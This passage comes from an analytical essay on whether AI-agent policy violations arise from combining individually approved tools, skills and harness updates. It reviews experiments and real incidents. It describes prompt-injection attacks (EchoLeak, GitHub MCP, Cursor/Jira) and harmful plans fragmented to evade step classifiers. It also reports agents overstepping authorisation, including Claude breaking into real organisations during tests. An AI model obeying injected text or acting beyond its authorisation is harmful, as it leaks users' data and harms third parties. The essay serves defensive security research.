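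The maps described so far show whether an attacker can reach a target. Xu's model of spreading attacks shows whether defenders can clear an attack from a network, and engineers can use it to calculate how many connections are safe.

Suppose two fully connected networks have 10 machines each, and the ratio of defence to attack, β/γ, is 15. As in the earlier example with 100 machines, both networks recover while separate, but not once they are joined. Each has a largest eigenvalue λ of 9, which is below 15, but if an engineer connects every machine to every other, λ rises to 19.

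The engineer could also join them less completely. With a single link between the networks, λ is the larger solution of λ² − 9λ − 1 = 0, which is about 9.11, so the danger hardly changes. If each machine has links to d machines in the other network, every machine has 9 + d links in total and λ is 9 + d. The results are as follows:

| Links from each machine to the other network | Total links between the networks | λ | Attack dies out if β/γ is 15 |
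|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | Yes |
| 5 | 50 | 14 | Yes |
| 7 | 70 | 16 | No |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | No |

An engineer could therefore add half of the possible links and still expect the network to recover.

However, the map provides only λ. The engineer has to estimate β and γ from how quickly defenders clean machines and how often attacks succeed. If the true ratio is 13 instead of 15, the design with 50 links is no longer safe, although the map is the same. The model also gives every machine the same chance of recovery and every link the same chance of carrying an attack. In a real network, a few badly defended machines might make the calculation too optimistic.

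### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs' toxic flow analysis applies similar reasoning to the tools available to an agent. The software draws a graph of the orders in which the agent might call its tools. It labels each tool by how trustworthy its content is, how sensitive its data is, and whether it can send data out. It then looks for sequences that would lead to a breach and scores each one. The analysis can use both a description of the system and records of what agents do at runtime.

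The number of dangerous combinations can grow much faster than the number of tools. Suppose a company has four tools that read untrusted content, five that read private data and three that can send data out, with no tool in more than one group. Checking each tool separately takes 12 reviews. But there are 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 ways to choose one tool from each group, and each combination has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Adding another tool that can send data out requires only one more review but raises the number of dangerous combinations to 80.

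Twelve correct labels are still enough to find all 60, because a program can generate the combinations from them. This is a good reason to review tools separately, as long as each review records the information the map needs and not only that the tool "works as described".

Some combinations of tools will be more dangerous than others. A tool may be able to send data only to approved addresses, or the harness may prevent certain tools from running in the same session. A detailed graph can include these limits, which a simple count of combinations leaves out.

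*Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), an assessment by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, calls the technique promising but "still in its early stages". Invariant Labs, announcing its own product, describes toxic flow analysis as the first principled approach to reducing the attack surface of AI applications. The announcement gives no figures for missed flows or false alarms, so it is hard to know how much a company should trust a result that shows no toxic flows.

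### What the map leaves out

A map can include only what its makers know about. Snyk now offers toxic flow analysis in a scanner called Agent Scan, which finds agents, skills and MCP servers by searching configuration files on a user's machine. It then connects to the servers and retrieves descriptions of their tools. If a tool is described only as converting files to text but also loads any web address it finds in a file, a map based on that description may omit a way for data to escape. The map may also omit the image addresses that Google warns about.

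Millen encountered this problem with encrypted links. Suppose two computers communicate through a pair of encryption devices. The devices pass Secret information between the computers as they should, so an attacker can move information along this route without defeating them. But if the analyst draws only the physical cables, the attacker seems to have to defeat a very strong encryption device. To show the cascade, the analyst has to add a line for the logical connection between the computers.

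Some connections don't involve a cable. Millen discusses the argument that networks add no new danger, since people could always carry tapes from one computer to another. He replies that doing this routinely may be a reason to include the tapes in the analysis. The coding agents that leak a secret through a shared file are a modern version of this, because neither sends the other a message.

A map also goes out of date when the operator of a server changes what a tool does after a company has scanned it, or when employees connect new tools without telling the security team. Agent Scan can repeat its checks at regular intervals, which shortens the time the map is wrong. But scanning has its own risk, because the scanner has to start servers that run on the user's machine to get their descriptions. Snyk warns users to scan untrusted servers in an isolated environment.

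These omissions suggest that companies often won't have a full map, which is a good reason to be careful when a scanner finds nothing. They don't support the claim that the risk can't be predicted even from a full map, because the route appears once an analyst adds the image address, the encrypted connection or the shared file.

The model's choices are harder to include in the map, because an agent may combine its tools in any order as it runs. An analyst can draw every possible order, but the map won't show how often the model will follow instructions in a stranger's message. Records of past behaviour help, but a new attack may succeed much more often than old ones did. Researchers have to run agents and attack them to estimate these rates.

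### When no general method exists

Even a complete map may not be enough to calculate the risk if a system can keep adding to itself. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a general model of permissions, a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. Commands can check whether certain rights are present and then add or remove rights, or create or delete subjects and objects.

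Harrison and colleagues asked whether a given subject could ever acquire a particular right to a given object. If nobody can create new subjects or objects, a computer can in principle always work out the answer, because there are only finitely many possible tables of rights. For example, three programs, three files and two kinds of right give 18 possible entries and therefore 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible tables. The computer can start from the current table and try every command on each table it reaches until it finds no new tables.

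When commands can create new subjects and objects, the number of possible tables has no limit. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can then correctly predict, for every system, whether a dangerous right will leak. *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005) outlines the proof, which uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. In the usual version, each subject represents one square of the tape, and its rights record the symbol written there. Commands change the rights to match the machine's changes to the symbols, and create another subject when the machine needs more tape. The dangerous right appears only if the machine stops. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore always predict whether a Turing machine will stop, which Alan Turing had proved impossible.

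This result is the best support for the claim that the risk can't be predicted, because it holds even when the analyst has the whole initial table and every command. A systematic search will eventually find a leak if one is possible. Otherwise the search may run forever, and the analyst may never learn that the system is safe.

The theorem doesn't show that most systems are unpredictable. Harrison and colleagues found restricted cases in which an algorithm can always answer the question. In the same year, Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder presented a specific system for which the time needed to answer it grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter in the textbook *Computer Security*. Spera's calculation always finishes because the analyst fixes the list of capabilities in advance.

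The mail assistant is predictable for the same reason, since it has three tools and can't add any. If the company later let it create other agents, give them permissions and let them create their own agents, the number of possible arrangements would have no limit. Depending on the rules for passing on permissions, there might then be no general way to tell whether one of these agents could ever read a customer's record.

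The company could avoid this by limiting the number of agents. With at most ten agents, ten files and two kinds of permission, the table has 200 possible entries. A computer could then answer the question in principle, but there are about 10⁶⁰ possible tables, so checking them one by one would take far too long. If the company also assumes, as attack graphs do, that agents never lose a permission, the computer can start with the current table and add permissions until nothing changes, which takes at most 200 additions.

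## Whether agents built from approved parts break policy: controlled experiments

Experiments on working agents can measure how often violations occur, which a map doesn't show. They can also directly test the claim that testing each part separately can't reveal these violations. Researchers combine parts that have each passed a check, give the agent some work and count the violations. The count alone doesn't support the claim, because the agent might have broken the same rules with only one of the parts.

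### What an experiment has to compare

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works led from Johns Hopkins University, propose a standard of evidence for this problem. They study groups of agents that affect one another through messages, shared memory, joint decisions or delegated actions, and they distinguish four kinds of security failure:

- An inherited failure is about as common and as serious without the interaction as with it.
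- An amplified failure can happen without the interaction, but the interaction makes it more likely, more widespread, more persistent or more damaging.
- A failure caused by composition appears only when the agents or steps come together.
- Some failures are defined only between agents, such as collusion or the manipulation of a vote.

A removal test separates the first three kinds. The researcher reproduces the failure, takes away one connection or component, and tries again. Suppose the company splits the mail assistant into two agents, one that reads mail and one that looks up records and replies. An attacker sends 100 hostile messages to the pair, and then the researcher cuts the link and gives the same messages directly to the second agent. The results might look like this:

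| Kind of failure | Leaks with both agents | Leaks with the second agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 30 | 30 |
| Amplified | 30 | 10 |
| Caused by composition | 30 | 0 |

A single agent cannot collude, so for experiments on collusion, Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the group and varying how its members relate, for example by changing which agents can exchange messages.

A removal test can also give a positive result simply because the system has stopped working and can't leak anything. A good experiment therefore counts completed tasks as well as violations.

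Few researchers have made these comparisons. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that mainly evaluated the security of groups of agents. In 21 of them, at least one failure they studied could also affect a single agent, but only six of the 21 included a run with one agent. The other 15 show that an attack works against a group, but not whether the group made it worse. An overlapping set of 36 works studied failures with no single-agent counterpart, and only 12 of these varied the relation in question.

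Detailed records don't fill this gap. Twenty of the 44 works recorded everything the agents did, but such a record can show that one agent received hostile text and another misused a tool without showing that the first event caused the second. Yang and colleagues therefore want researchers to rerun the failure with something changed. They also warn against assuming that interaction always increases risk, since the same arrangement may reduce it with a different model or set of roles.

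Their review excludes systems in which one agent performs every step, so it would exclude the mail assistant in its original form. The removal test still works for such a system if the researcher removes a tool or a skill instead of an agent.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) began this line of experiments with separate models in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They split harmful tasks into subtasks, giving the difficult but harmless ones to a capable, well-behaved model and the easy but malicious ones to a weaker model willing to do them. Together, the two models produced vulnerable code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either did alone. The weaker model counted as "safe" only because it couldn't do the difficult parts. In these experiments the attacker combined the models, whereas in an agent a developer or user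 has usually connected the parts before an attack.

### Skills that passed a scan

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive of these experiments on skills in *CoSA*. They define a "Conflict of Skills" as a policy violation that arises when an agent reuses the output of one approved skill in another. The skills came from ClawHub, a public catalogue. To be approved, a skill had to pass a static scan, which checks its instructions, scripts and other files for hidden attacks, undeclared behaviour and openly unsafe content without running the skill.

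The first experiment used 60 custom-written requests that named the skills or steps the agent should use. The agent tried each request once with all the relevant skills and once with only one of them. The model, harness, permissions and ordinary tools stayed the same. A run counted as a violation only if protected information reached an unauthorised recipient, a lasting change occurred without authorisation, or an unauthorised program started.

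The agent violated policy on 41 of the 60 requests when it had several skills and on five when it had one, so at least 36 requests changed from compliant to violating when the other skills became available. The agent completed 55 tasks in each condition, so the extra violations don't seem to come from completing more tasks.

One request concerned a job candidate. The first skill scored how well she fitted the role and the second recommended a next step, but neither could change the company's hiring system. The third could change it but did not assess candidates. The agent took the recommendation as a reason to act and moved her from "panel calibration" to "final interview", although nobody had authorised the change. Zheng, Li and colleagues describe this as an assessment turning into an authorisation as it passed from one skill to another.

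The hiring system was also partly at fault. It logged that the request carried no valid authorisation but made the change anyway. OWASP advises builders to check authorisation in the system that receives an agent's request, and this one fell short of that standard. The researchers built it as a simulated service to record what agents did, so they probably made it permissive on purpose. But a company whose hiring system rejected unauthorised requests would not have had this violation.

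In another case, the request included an instruction not to treat a document's relevance to the task as permission to send it. The agent sent the document to an outside workspace anyway, which looks at least partly like the model failing to follow instructions.

The comparison with one skill is also weaker than it first appears. Each request had only one such control, so the researchers never showed that every skill involved was safe by itself. If the control for the job candidate kept only the skill that scores people, the agent would unsurprisingly leave the hiring system alone. The result would be more impressive if the agent had kept only the skill that updates the system, since the request asked for an update. The equal completion rates help, but they are a little puzzling, because an agent with only the scoring skill would have needed another way to finish the job, perhaps through its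 ordinary tools, unless the researchers also gave credit for stopping short of the update.

The researchers chose skill combinations they expected to be dangerous and named them in the requests, so the 68% violation rate doesn't estimate how often agents would violate policy on their own. They say the experiment was meant to find out how conflicts arise. For the no-local-test claim, it is good evidence that a static scan misses violations that appear when skills work together, and weaker evidence that running each skill alone would have missed them too.

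### Adding a few approved skills

In their second experiment, Zheng, Li and colleagues let the agent choose which skills to use. They wrote 288 tasks in recruiting, finance, IT and general business, with requests that described what the user wanted without mentioning skills. For each field, they assembled a pool of 49 to 73 real skills that had passed the scan. They then played an attacker who could add skills but not change the existing ones, the model or the permissions.

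The attacker worked from public descriptions of the skills, without seeing the tasks. A language model proposed new skills that would either supply a missing step or change how existing skills passed information and decisions to each other. Every new skill had to pass the same scan, and their number could not exceed 5% of the original pool. This limit allowed two new skills in recruiting and three in each of the other fields, for a total of 11.

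Five models attempted every task in three harnesses, once with the original pool and once with the additions, for 4,320 runs in each condition. A language model then judged from the record of each run whether a violation had taken effect. Violations rose from 1,513 runs (35.02%) to 2,525 (58.45%).

The violation rate rose for all 15 combinations of model and harness, by about 8 points for GPT-5.6 in OpenCode and about 35 for MiniMax-M3 in OpenHands. GPT-5.6 had the lowest rate and the smallest increase in every harness. This gives some support to the view that the model is to blame, but GPT-5.6 still violated policy in roughly a third of its runs after the additions.

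GPT-5.6 and MiniMax-M3 each read at least one of the new skills in about 83% of their runs, so how often they opened the skills doesn't explain why violations rose by an average of about 11 points for GPT-5.6 and 30 for MiniMax-M3. Across all the groups of tasks, how often the added skills were read barely correlated with the increase in violations (r = 0.058, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). How a model used the skills seems to have mattered more than whether it read them.

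A larger pool was not dangerous in itself. In the OpenClaw harness, the researchers compared several kinds of addition:

| Skills in the pool | Runs that violated policy |
|---|---|
| Original pool | 31.94% |
| Plus ordinary approved skills, chosen at random | 26.39% |
| Plus skills designed for the attack, chosen at random | 43.40% |
| Plus skills designed for the attack, chosen by the attacker's method | 54.24% |

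Adding ordinary skills lowered the violation rate, which fits the warning from Yang and colleagues that interaction can also reduce risk. The researchers drew only one random set for each of the table's two middle rows, so a different draw could give a different rate. But the results make it hard to argue that violations rise simply because an agent has more skills to choose from.

Each task ran only once per condition, which weakens some conclusions more than others, but chance is a poor explanation for the overall increase. If the runs were independent, chance would usually change the difference between two samples this large by only a point or so. The runs are not fully independent, however, because they share tasks. The whole effect also depends on 11 added skills, and another attacker's 11 might do considerably better or worse.

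Relying on single runs is a bigger problem when explaining individual violations. After the additions, 1,162 runs violated policy on tasks that had complied with it in the original pool, while 150 runs went from violating to complying. Some of those 150 improvements may be due to chance, which should also have produced some of the 1,162 new violations. The researchers looked for a chain of reuse connecting an added skill to the harm in each new violation, using chains proposed by GPT-5, and all 1,162 cases met the criterion. Because no case failed, the results don't show that the method can reject one. Removing the added skill from each violating run and repeating the task several times would be more convincing.

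Before any attack, agents using only approved skills violated policy in more than a third of their runs. Ordinary skills could already conflict with one another, or these models could often break policy on such tasks whatever skills they have. Running the same tasks with no skills, or with one at a time, would help to separate these explanations. The experiment shows that approved additions can amplify the risk, but it doesn't show what caused the violations that occurred before the attack.

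### Requests that pass one step at a time

Companies also check agents while they work, often by running each step through a classifier that looks for unsafe text. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an ordinary-sounding request could get a harmful plan past such checks. One model, the orchestrator, split each request into three subtasks for other agents.

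In one scenario, an employee asks for an online dashboard of customer account data so that board members can view it on their own devices. The orchestrator plans to extract the records, reformat them and publish them to an outside service. This would put personal data outside the company without the agreement that company policy requires. The employee plants no hidden text and does nothing more after making the request.

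The researchers used 14 such requests, written by a language model to sound legitimate. The orchestrator was an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. A plan counted as a successful attack if it passed the checks on its individual subtasks and two other models judged that the whole plan violated policy. Ten of the 14 plans (71%) succeeded. With a smaller orchestrator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the success rate was 36%, partly because that model often failed to produce a plan.

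Only two of the six classifier families decided whether a subtask passed, although every subtask passed all six according to the abstract. A third, WildGuard, flagged 16 of the 42 subtasks. It also flagged 7 of 24 harmless ones, and overall it was no better than guessing. The agents were simulated, so the study shows that a model can write such plans but not whether a real company's system would carry them out.

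### Changes that are safe one at a time

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest design. Some recent harnesses update themselves as an agent gains experience, by saving new memories, rewriting prompts and skills, or adding tools. The paper tests whether two updates can each be safe and useful alone but unsafe together, even with no attacker involved.

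Their opening illustration has a rule that members of an authorised group may use the bank accounts in the agent's memory. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account to the memory. To test a pair of updates like this, the researchers ran the same request in four configurations:

| Bob is in the group | The account is in memory | Can Bob use the account? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
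| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

A pair of updates was eligible only if the original harness was safe and each update, tested alone, was safe and still let the agent do its task. An eligible pair counted as a compositional failure if the two updates together produced a violation. The experiments also included sets of three updates, which were eligible only if the original harness, each single update and every pair passed.

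| Test environment | Updates combined | Cases run | Eligible | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 2 | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.01% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.18% |
| Agent Security Bench | 2 | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.53% |
| AgentDojo (banking) | 3 | 540 | 138 | 15 | 10.87% |
| Agent Security Bench | 3 | 681 | 578 | 3 | 0.52% |

This experiment supports the no-local-test claim better than the experiments on skills do, because the researchers ran each update by itself instead of only scanning its text, and they used the same request that later caused trouble. Something similar to what Spera's model shows in theory happened here with a working agent. The 18 failures with three updates are also a real case of the problem Rushby describes, since testing every pair would have missed them.

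Testing every combination soon takes a lot of work, as it does with tools. A harness with ten versions each of its memory, instructions and tools has 30 versions to test individually, but 1,300 ways to combine versions of two or three of these components.

The 22 failures in AgentDojo are closer to one finding repeated many times than to 22 separate findings, because all 60 requests were variants of one refund-calculation task and every pair included the same new tool. All the experiments used a single model, Qwen3-32B, and other models may behave differently.

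Chance could also account for some failures, even with the strict eligibility rule. If an agent broke policy in 2% of its runs whatever the harness contained, most pairs would still pass when each update was tested alone, and about 2% of those pairs would then fail when the updates were combined. That is close to the rate in Agent Security Bench. Zhang and colleagues checked the agent's actions in each case for evidence that the violation depended on both updates, so chance is less likely to explain all the failures. Repeating all four configurations several times would be a better safeguard.

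Testing updates one at a time was also useful. In AgentDojo, 443 of the 600 cases were ineligible because the original harness or a single update was already unsafe, or because an update spoiled the task. In Agent-SafetyBench, 171 of 182 cases were ineligible for the same reasons. Testing each update alone would have given a company reason to reject many of these before considering any combination.

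The researchers counted a failure as compositional only if it disappeared when either update was missing. At least two single changes would therefore stop each failure, removing one update or removing the other, if the company can do without one of them.

### Sound parts or weak checks

In each of these experiments, "approved" means that a part passed a particular check, so defects that the check missed could still explain the policy violations. For example, a skill that turns a confidential report into a file ready for outsiders, without carrying over its restrictions, is arguably itself defective. A scan for hidden attack code would not find that defect, but a careful reviewer might.

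The fragmentation study contains good evidence for this reply. Ahad and colleagues also had a language model score each subtask alone against company policy, using the same five-point rubric as for whole plans. In 12 of the 14 scenarios, at least one subtask scored four, high enough to count as a violation for a whole plan. In a separate step-by-step analysis, the same model found a violation within a single subtask in all 14. The researchers conclude that the gap is between classifiers that react to surface wording and models that reason about meaning.

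Their own test for harm that appears only in the whole plan was positive in one of 14 scenarios, and that scenario was not among the ten successful attacks. This is in tension with their claim to have proved that a better classifier of single subtasks could not close the gap. The proof shows that a plan gets through if every subtask scores below the classifier's threshold. It does not rule out that a better classifier would score some of those subtasks above the threshold.

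In the dashboard request, for example, such a classifier might notice the publishing step, because the policy requires a data protection agreement before the company shares data with an outside dashboard. A reviewer who knew this clause could have questioned that step without seeing the other two.

However, a check can also catch every attack by objecting to nearly everything, so its false alarms matter as much as its successes. The study used eight harmless plans for comparison:

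| Check | What it examined | Risky requests flagged, out of 14 | Harmless plans flagged, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two screening classifiers | Single subtasks | 0 | 0 |
| Policy rubric | Single subtasks | 12 | No figure given |
| Prompt-injection detector | Whole plan | 11 | 8 |
| Policy judge | Whole plan | 10 | 0 |

The prompt-injection detector was given the whole plan but was still useless, because it also flagged everything harmless. Giving a check more of the system to examine does not help if it looks for the wrong thing. Similarly, in the study of skills, a Cisco scanner that looks for risks across several skills gave one high-severity warning for each original pool, and the same number after the attacker's additions.

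The policy judge did much better, though its score of ten is somewhat inflated because a plan had to fail this judge to count as a successful attack. The table doesn't show how often the rubric flagged subtasks from harmless plans, which would be its most informative number. If that rate were low, a good review of single subtasks would have been enough. When it scored whole plans, the rubric flagged about 36% of requests that the researchers had rewritten to comply with policy, so it may well raise many false alarms on single subtasks too.

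Weak checks don't explain the harness experiments as well, because each update passed a real test on the same request. Even so, another kind of local review might have caught some of the failures. In Agent Security Bench, the new tools could take serious actions, such as changing grades or authorising treatment, and the researchers deliberately left out tasks that might call for those actions. OWASP would call this excessive functionality. A reviewer could have rejected each tool by comparing it with the tasks in the experiment, without running anything. In a real company, the reviewer might have to accept the same tool because the agent could need it for other work.

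So the no-local-test claim holds up well against static scans and simple classifiers, which are cheap enough to use on every skill or step. It is less certain against reviewers who know the policy, understand what a part is for and try it on difficult inputs. To find out whether the parts were sound, an experiment would have to keep the quality of the review fixed and vary how much of the system the reviewer sees:

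1. Collect combinations that violate policy in repeated runs, along with similar combinations that don't.
2. Give the same reviewer, whether a person or a model, one of four things: a single part; the part and the company's policy; the part, the policy and examples of what other parts will send it; or the whole system.
3. Adjust the reviewer's threshold so that it objects to the same share of harmless cases each time.
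4. Repeat this with weaker and stronger reviewers.

If strong reviewers of single parts find nearly as many violations as strong reviewers of whole systems, the original checks were weak. If the reviewers of single parts find far fewer, the parts were probably sound and the danger depended on how they were combined.

The intermediate stages would show what information a local review lacks. If most violations become visible once the reviewer reads the policy, as seems likely for the dashboard, a company could keep reviewing parts separately and give its reviewers the policy. If reviewers also need realistic inputs from the other parts, the review is no longer entirely local, because someone has to know what a part will be connected to before testing it.

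## Whether real incidents had one cause

Researchers can rerun an experiment with one part removed, but people who investigate a real breach often have only a record of what happened. They trace the events back to something they call the cause. Two investigators can agree on every event and still name different causes, such as a carelessly granted permission or a model that was easy to trick.

### How investigators pick out a cause

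In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. Together these conditions were enough, but the others would not have been enough without the short circuit. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

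More formally, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y:

- "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P;
- neither A nor X is sufficient for P alone.

Someone who says that A caused P usually also implies that A and X were present and that the alternatives in Y were absent.

In the mail assistant's leak, P is a customer's record reaching a stranger. Let A be the assistant's ability to send mail to any address. X then contains the stranger's message, the lookup tool that releases any record, and the model's compliance with the message. Y contains other ways for a record to get out, such as an employee mistyping an address. A is therefore a cause of the leak. But the lookup tool, the message or the model's compliance could also serve as A, so the definition yields at least four causes. Mackie accepts that his analysis doesn't guarantee a unique cause.

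Investigators narrow the choice of cause by deciding which cases to compare. Mackie calls this range of cases the causal field. The cause has to distinguish the cases in which the result happened from those in which it didn't.

| Question about the mail assistant | What the compared cases have in common | What the answer picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it leak on Tuesday and not on Monday? | Model, tools and permissions | The stranger's message |
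| Why did it leak when another company's assistant, which received the same message, did not? | Model and message | The permission to send mail without approval |
| Why did it leak on this run and not on nine others like it? | Message, tools and permissions | The model's compliance |

A condition present throughout a field can't be the cause relative to that field. David C regards a model's susceptibility to injected instructions as permanent, so for him it belongs to the field and the cause must be something else. OpenAI hopes to train much of the susceptibility away, so it can treat the model as the cause. Mackie considers it largely arbitrary whether a feature counts as part of the field or as a possible cause. The choice is less arbitrary for someone who wants to prevent the next leak and can change only some of the conditions. A customer can withdraw a permission but can't retrain the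 model, and the model's developer is in the opposite position.

Mackie's account fits language models imperfectly. It assumes that some set of conditions guarantees the result, but a model may follow a message on one run and ignore it on the next. An investigator can count the model's compliance on that run as one of the conditions, but this makes the model a cause of every such leak by definition.

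The account is also hard to apply when two sufficient sets of conditions are present at once. If lightning and a burning cigarette reach the straw in a barn at the same moment, Mackie says, people hesitate to call either one the cause of the fire. Similarly, if the assistant leaked the same record by mail and through an image address, removing the sending tool would not stop the leak, so a removal test might wrongly rule out that tool as a cause.

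Being a cause is also different from being at fault, so testing the no-fault claim on real cases takes several questions:

1. Which conditions did the harm need together?
2. Did any component depart from its specification?
3. What did the system's owner name as the cause?
4. What did anyone change afterwards?
5. Did the same pattern appear elsewhere?

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail and documents. Microsoft finished repairing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. An outsider could send an employee one email and obtain private data from Copilot's context without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Labs' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), calls the technique an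 "LLM Scope Violation". The researchers told the press that an email with few privileges should not be able to interact with privileged data.

The attack needed an outsider's email among the material Copilot consults, private data in the same context, a model that followed the email's instructions, and a way for that data to get out. It also needed several safeguards to fail. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral, reports that the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts and a filter that removes links, among other defences. These failures are like the missing sprinkler in Mackie's house, because a working safeguard would have stopped the attack.

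It is debatable whether the safeguards were faulty. The classifier let through the kind of text Microsoft built it to catch, but under the CVE Program's advice, bypassing an imperfect detector usually doesn't count as a vulnerability. A link filter is closer to a fixed rule, so its failure looks more like an ordinary bug.

Microsoft called the problem "AI command injection in M365 Copilot" and gave it one identifier, CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own side and customers didn't have to do anything. This fits the component view well if Copilot counts as one component, but an engineer could also count the mailbox, the retrieval system, the model and the display as separate components, and the path runs through all of them. Because Microsoft owned the whole path, it could fix the product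 without deciding which part was at fault.

Ravia warns that, despite the repair, the technique may work on other chatbots and agents that retrieve documents. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short commentary with the same title as Aim Labs' report, Willison calls the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in "a dozen different products". Different teams built those products, so one programmer's mistake is unlikely to explain all the attacks.

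The attack was also a demonstration. RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that anyone used the attack maliciously.

### The GitHub data leak

GitHub is a site where programmers store code in public and private repositories. Its official MCP server lets an agent work with them. In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed that a stranger could lead a user's agent to leak data from private repositories by posting a malicious issue (a public comment or bug report).

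The server gave the agent all three parts of the lethal trifecta. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach private repositories because the server works through the user's own account. That makes it a confused deputy, much like the mail assistant. The leak also required the user to allow the agent's actions. In DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, Invariant Labs' researchers say that careful approval of each action would prevent the leak, but they suspect many users choose to "always allow" a tool.

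The same researchers say that the problem is architectural and that the server's code is not at fault. Public repositories are meant to accept issues from strangers, so accepting this one broke no rule. The user's settings are easier to criticise. BeyondMachines (2025), a security news service, advises users to give an agent access only to the repositories it needs, which is OWASP's principle of least privilege. This would have prevented the leak if the user needed help with only one public project. It would help less if the user wanted the agent to work on a public project and a private one together, because the task itself would require the dangerous combination.

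Choosing "always allow" is a misconfiguration only in the broad sense, unless the user's employer had a rule against it. Without such a rule, blaming the leak on this setting means judging it by a specification written after the leak.

GitHub's own explanation is missing from the record. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, part of the documentation for a security tool, akhilesharora reports finding no CVE identifier and no response from GitHub. Because akhilesharora is promoting a different kind of safeguard, this is only modest evidence about what GitHub did. Maple, in *The Dark Side of “Just Hooking Up” AI Agents to GitHub*, writes that nobody knew of an active attack at the time and that no easy, complete fix existed.

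### Cursor and Jira

The third case of 2025 involved products from two companies. Cursor is a programming tool with a built-in AI agent, and Atlassian's Jira is a system teams use to track requests and bugs. On 1 August, Marina Simakov of the security firm Zenity Labs showed that a malicious Jira ticket could lead Cursor's agent to send a developer's credentials to an attacker. Many companies turn emails to their support address into tickets, so the attacker might need only that address.

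Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) lists the conditions the attack needed. The agent read tickets that outsiders could write, it could read files on the developer's computer, and it could make web requests. Snyk Labs notes that public code changes could replace the tickets and a database could replace the files. Each tool is therefore a cause under the later version of Mackie's definition, summarised by Strevens (2007), which requires a cause to be a "non-redundant" part of the conditions rather than a "necessary" one. The Jira connection was non-redundant in this attack, even though another tool could have replaced it.

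Snyk Labs doesn't identify a tool that malfunctioned. Jira delivered the ticket, and Cursor's built-in tools read files and made requests as they should. That leaves the model as a possible cause. A developer could have told it in the system prompt not to search for secrets, but the attacker's ticket described the credentials without calling them secrets. The model would have broken a rule against ever sending credentials to outsiders, but it is less clear that it would have broken one that only prohibited searching for secrets. Snyk Labs concludes that such instructions help but can't fully secure an agent.

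Snyk Labs does not report an explanation from Cursor or Atlassian. It describes a change to its own scanner, MCP-Scan, which would previously have missed the attack because it checked servers that users had added themselves but not the tools built into Cursor. The scanner therefore did not account for two of the three abilities the attack needed. Invariant Labs had described the same three conditions for GitHub in May, so the pattern recurred in different products within about ten weeks.

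### Tests that reached the real internet

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it had meant to isolate during a test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of 141,006 runs Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

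Claude's task in the tests was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for security risks, built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet. In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude attacked the real company. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, it couldn't reach its intended target and broke into an unrelated company's application.

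Anthropic named a misconfiguration as the cause, and others repeated that explanation. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an incident register, says that misconfigured test environments led directly to the unauthorised access. The entry is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

The component view explains these incidents well, because they appear to meet its three conditions. Anthropic had described the environments as sealed before the runs began. Someone could have found the fault by trying to open an outside web page from the test machine. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. None of the 2025 cases meets all three conditions so clearly.

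Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which runs some tests with internet access on purpose because real attackers have it. If the two companies never agreed on the setting, the environment differed from what Anthropic expected but did not violate any specification that Irregular had accepted. However, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the access was unintentional, which makes it a misconfiguration even in the narrow sense.

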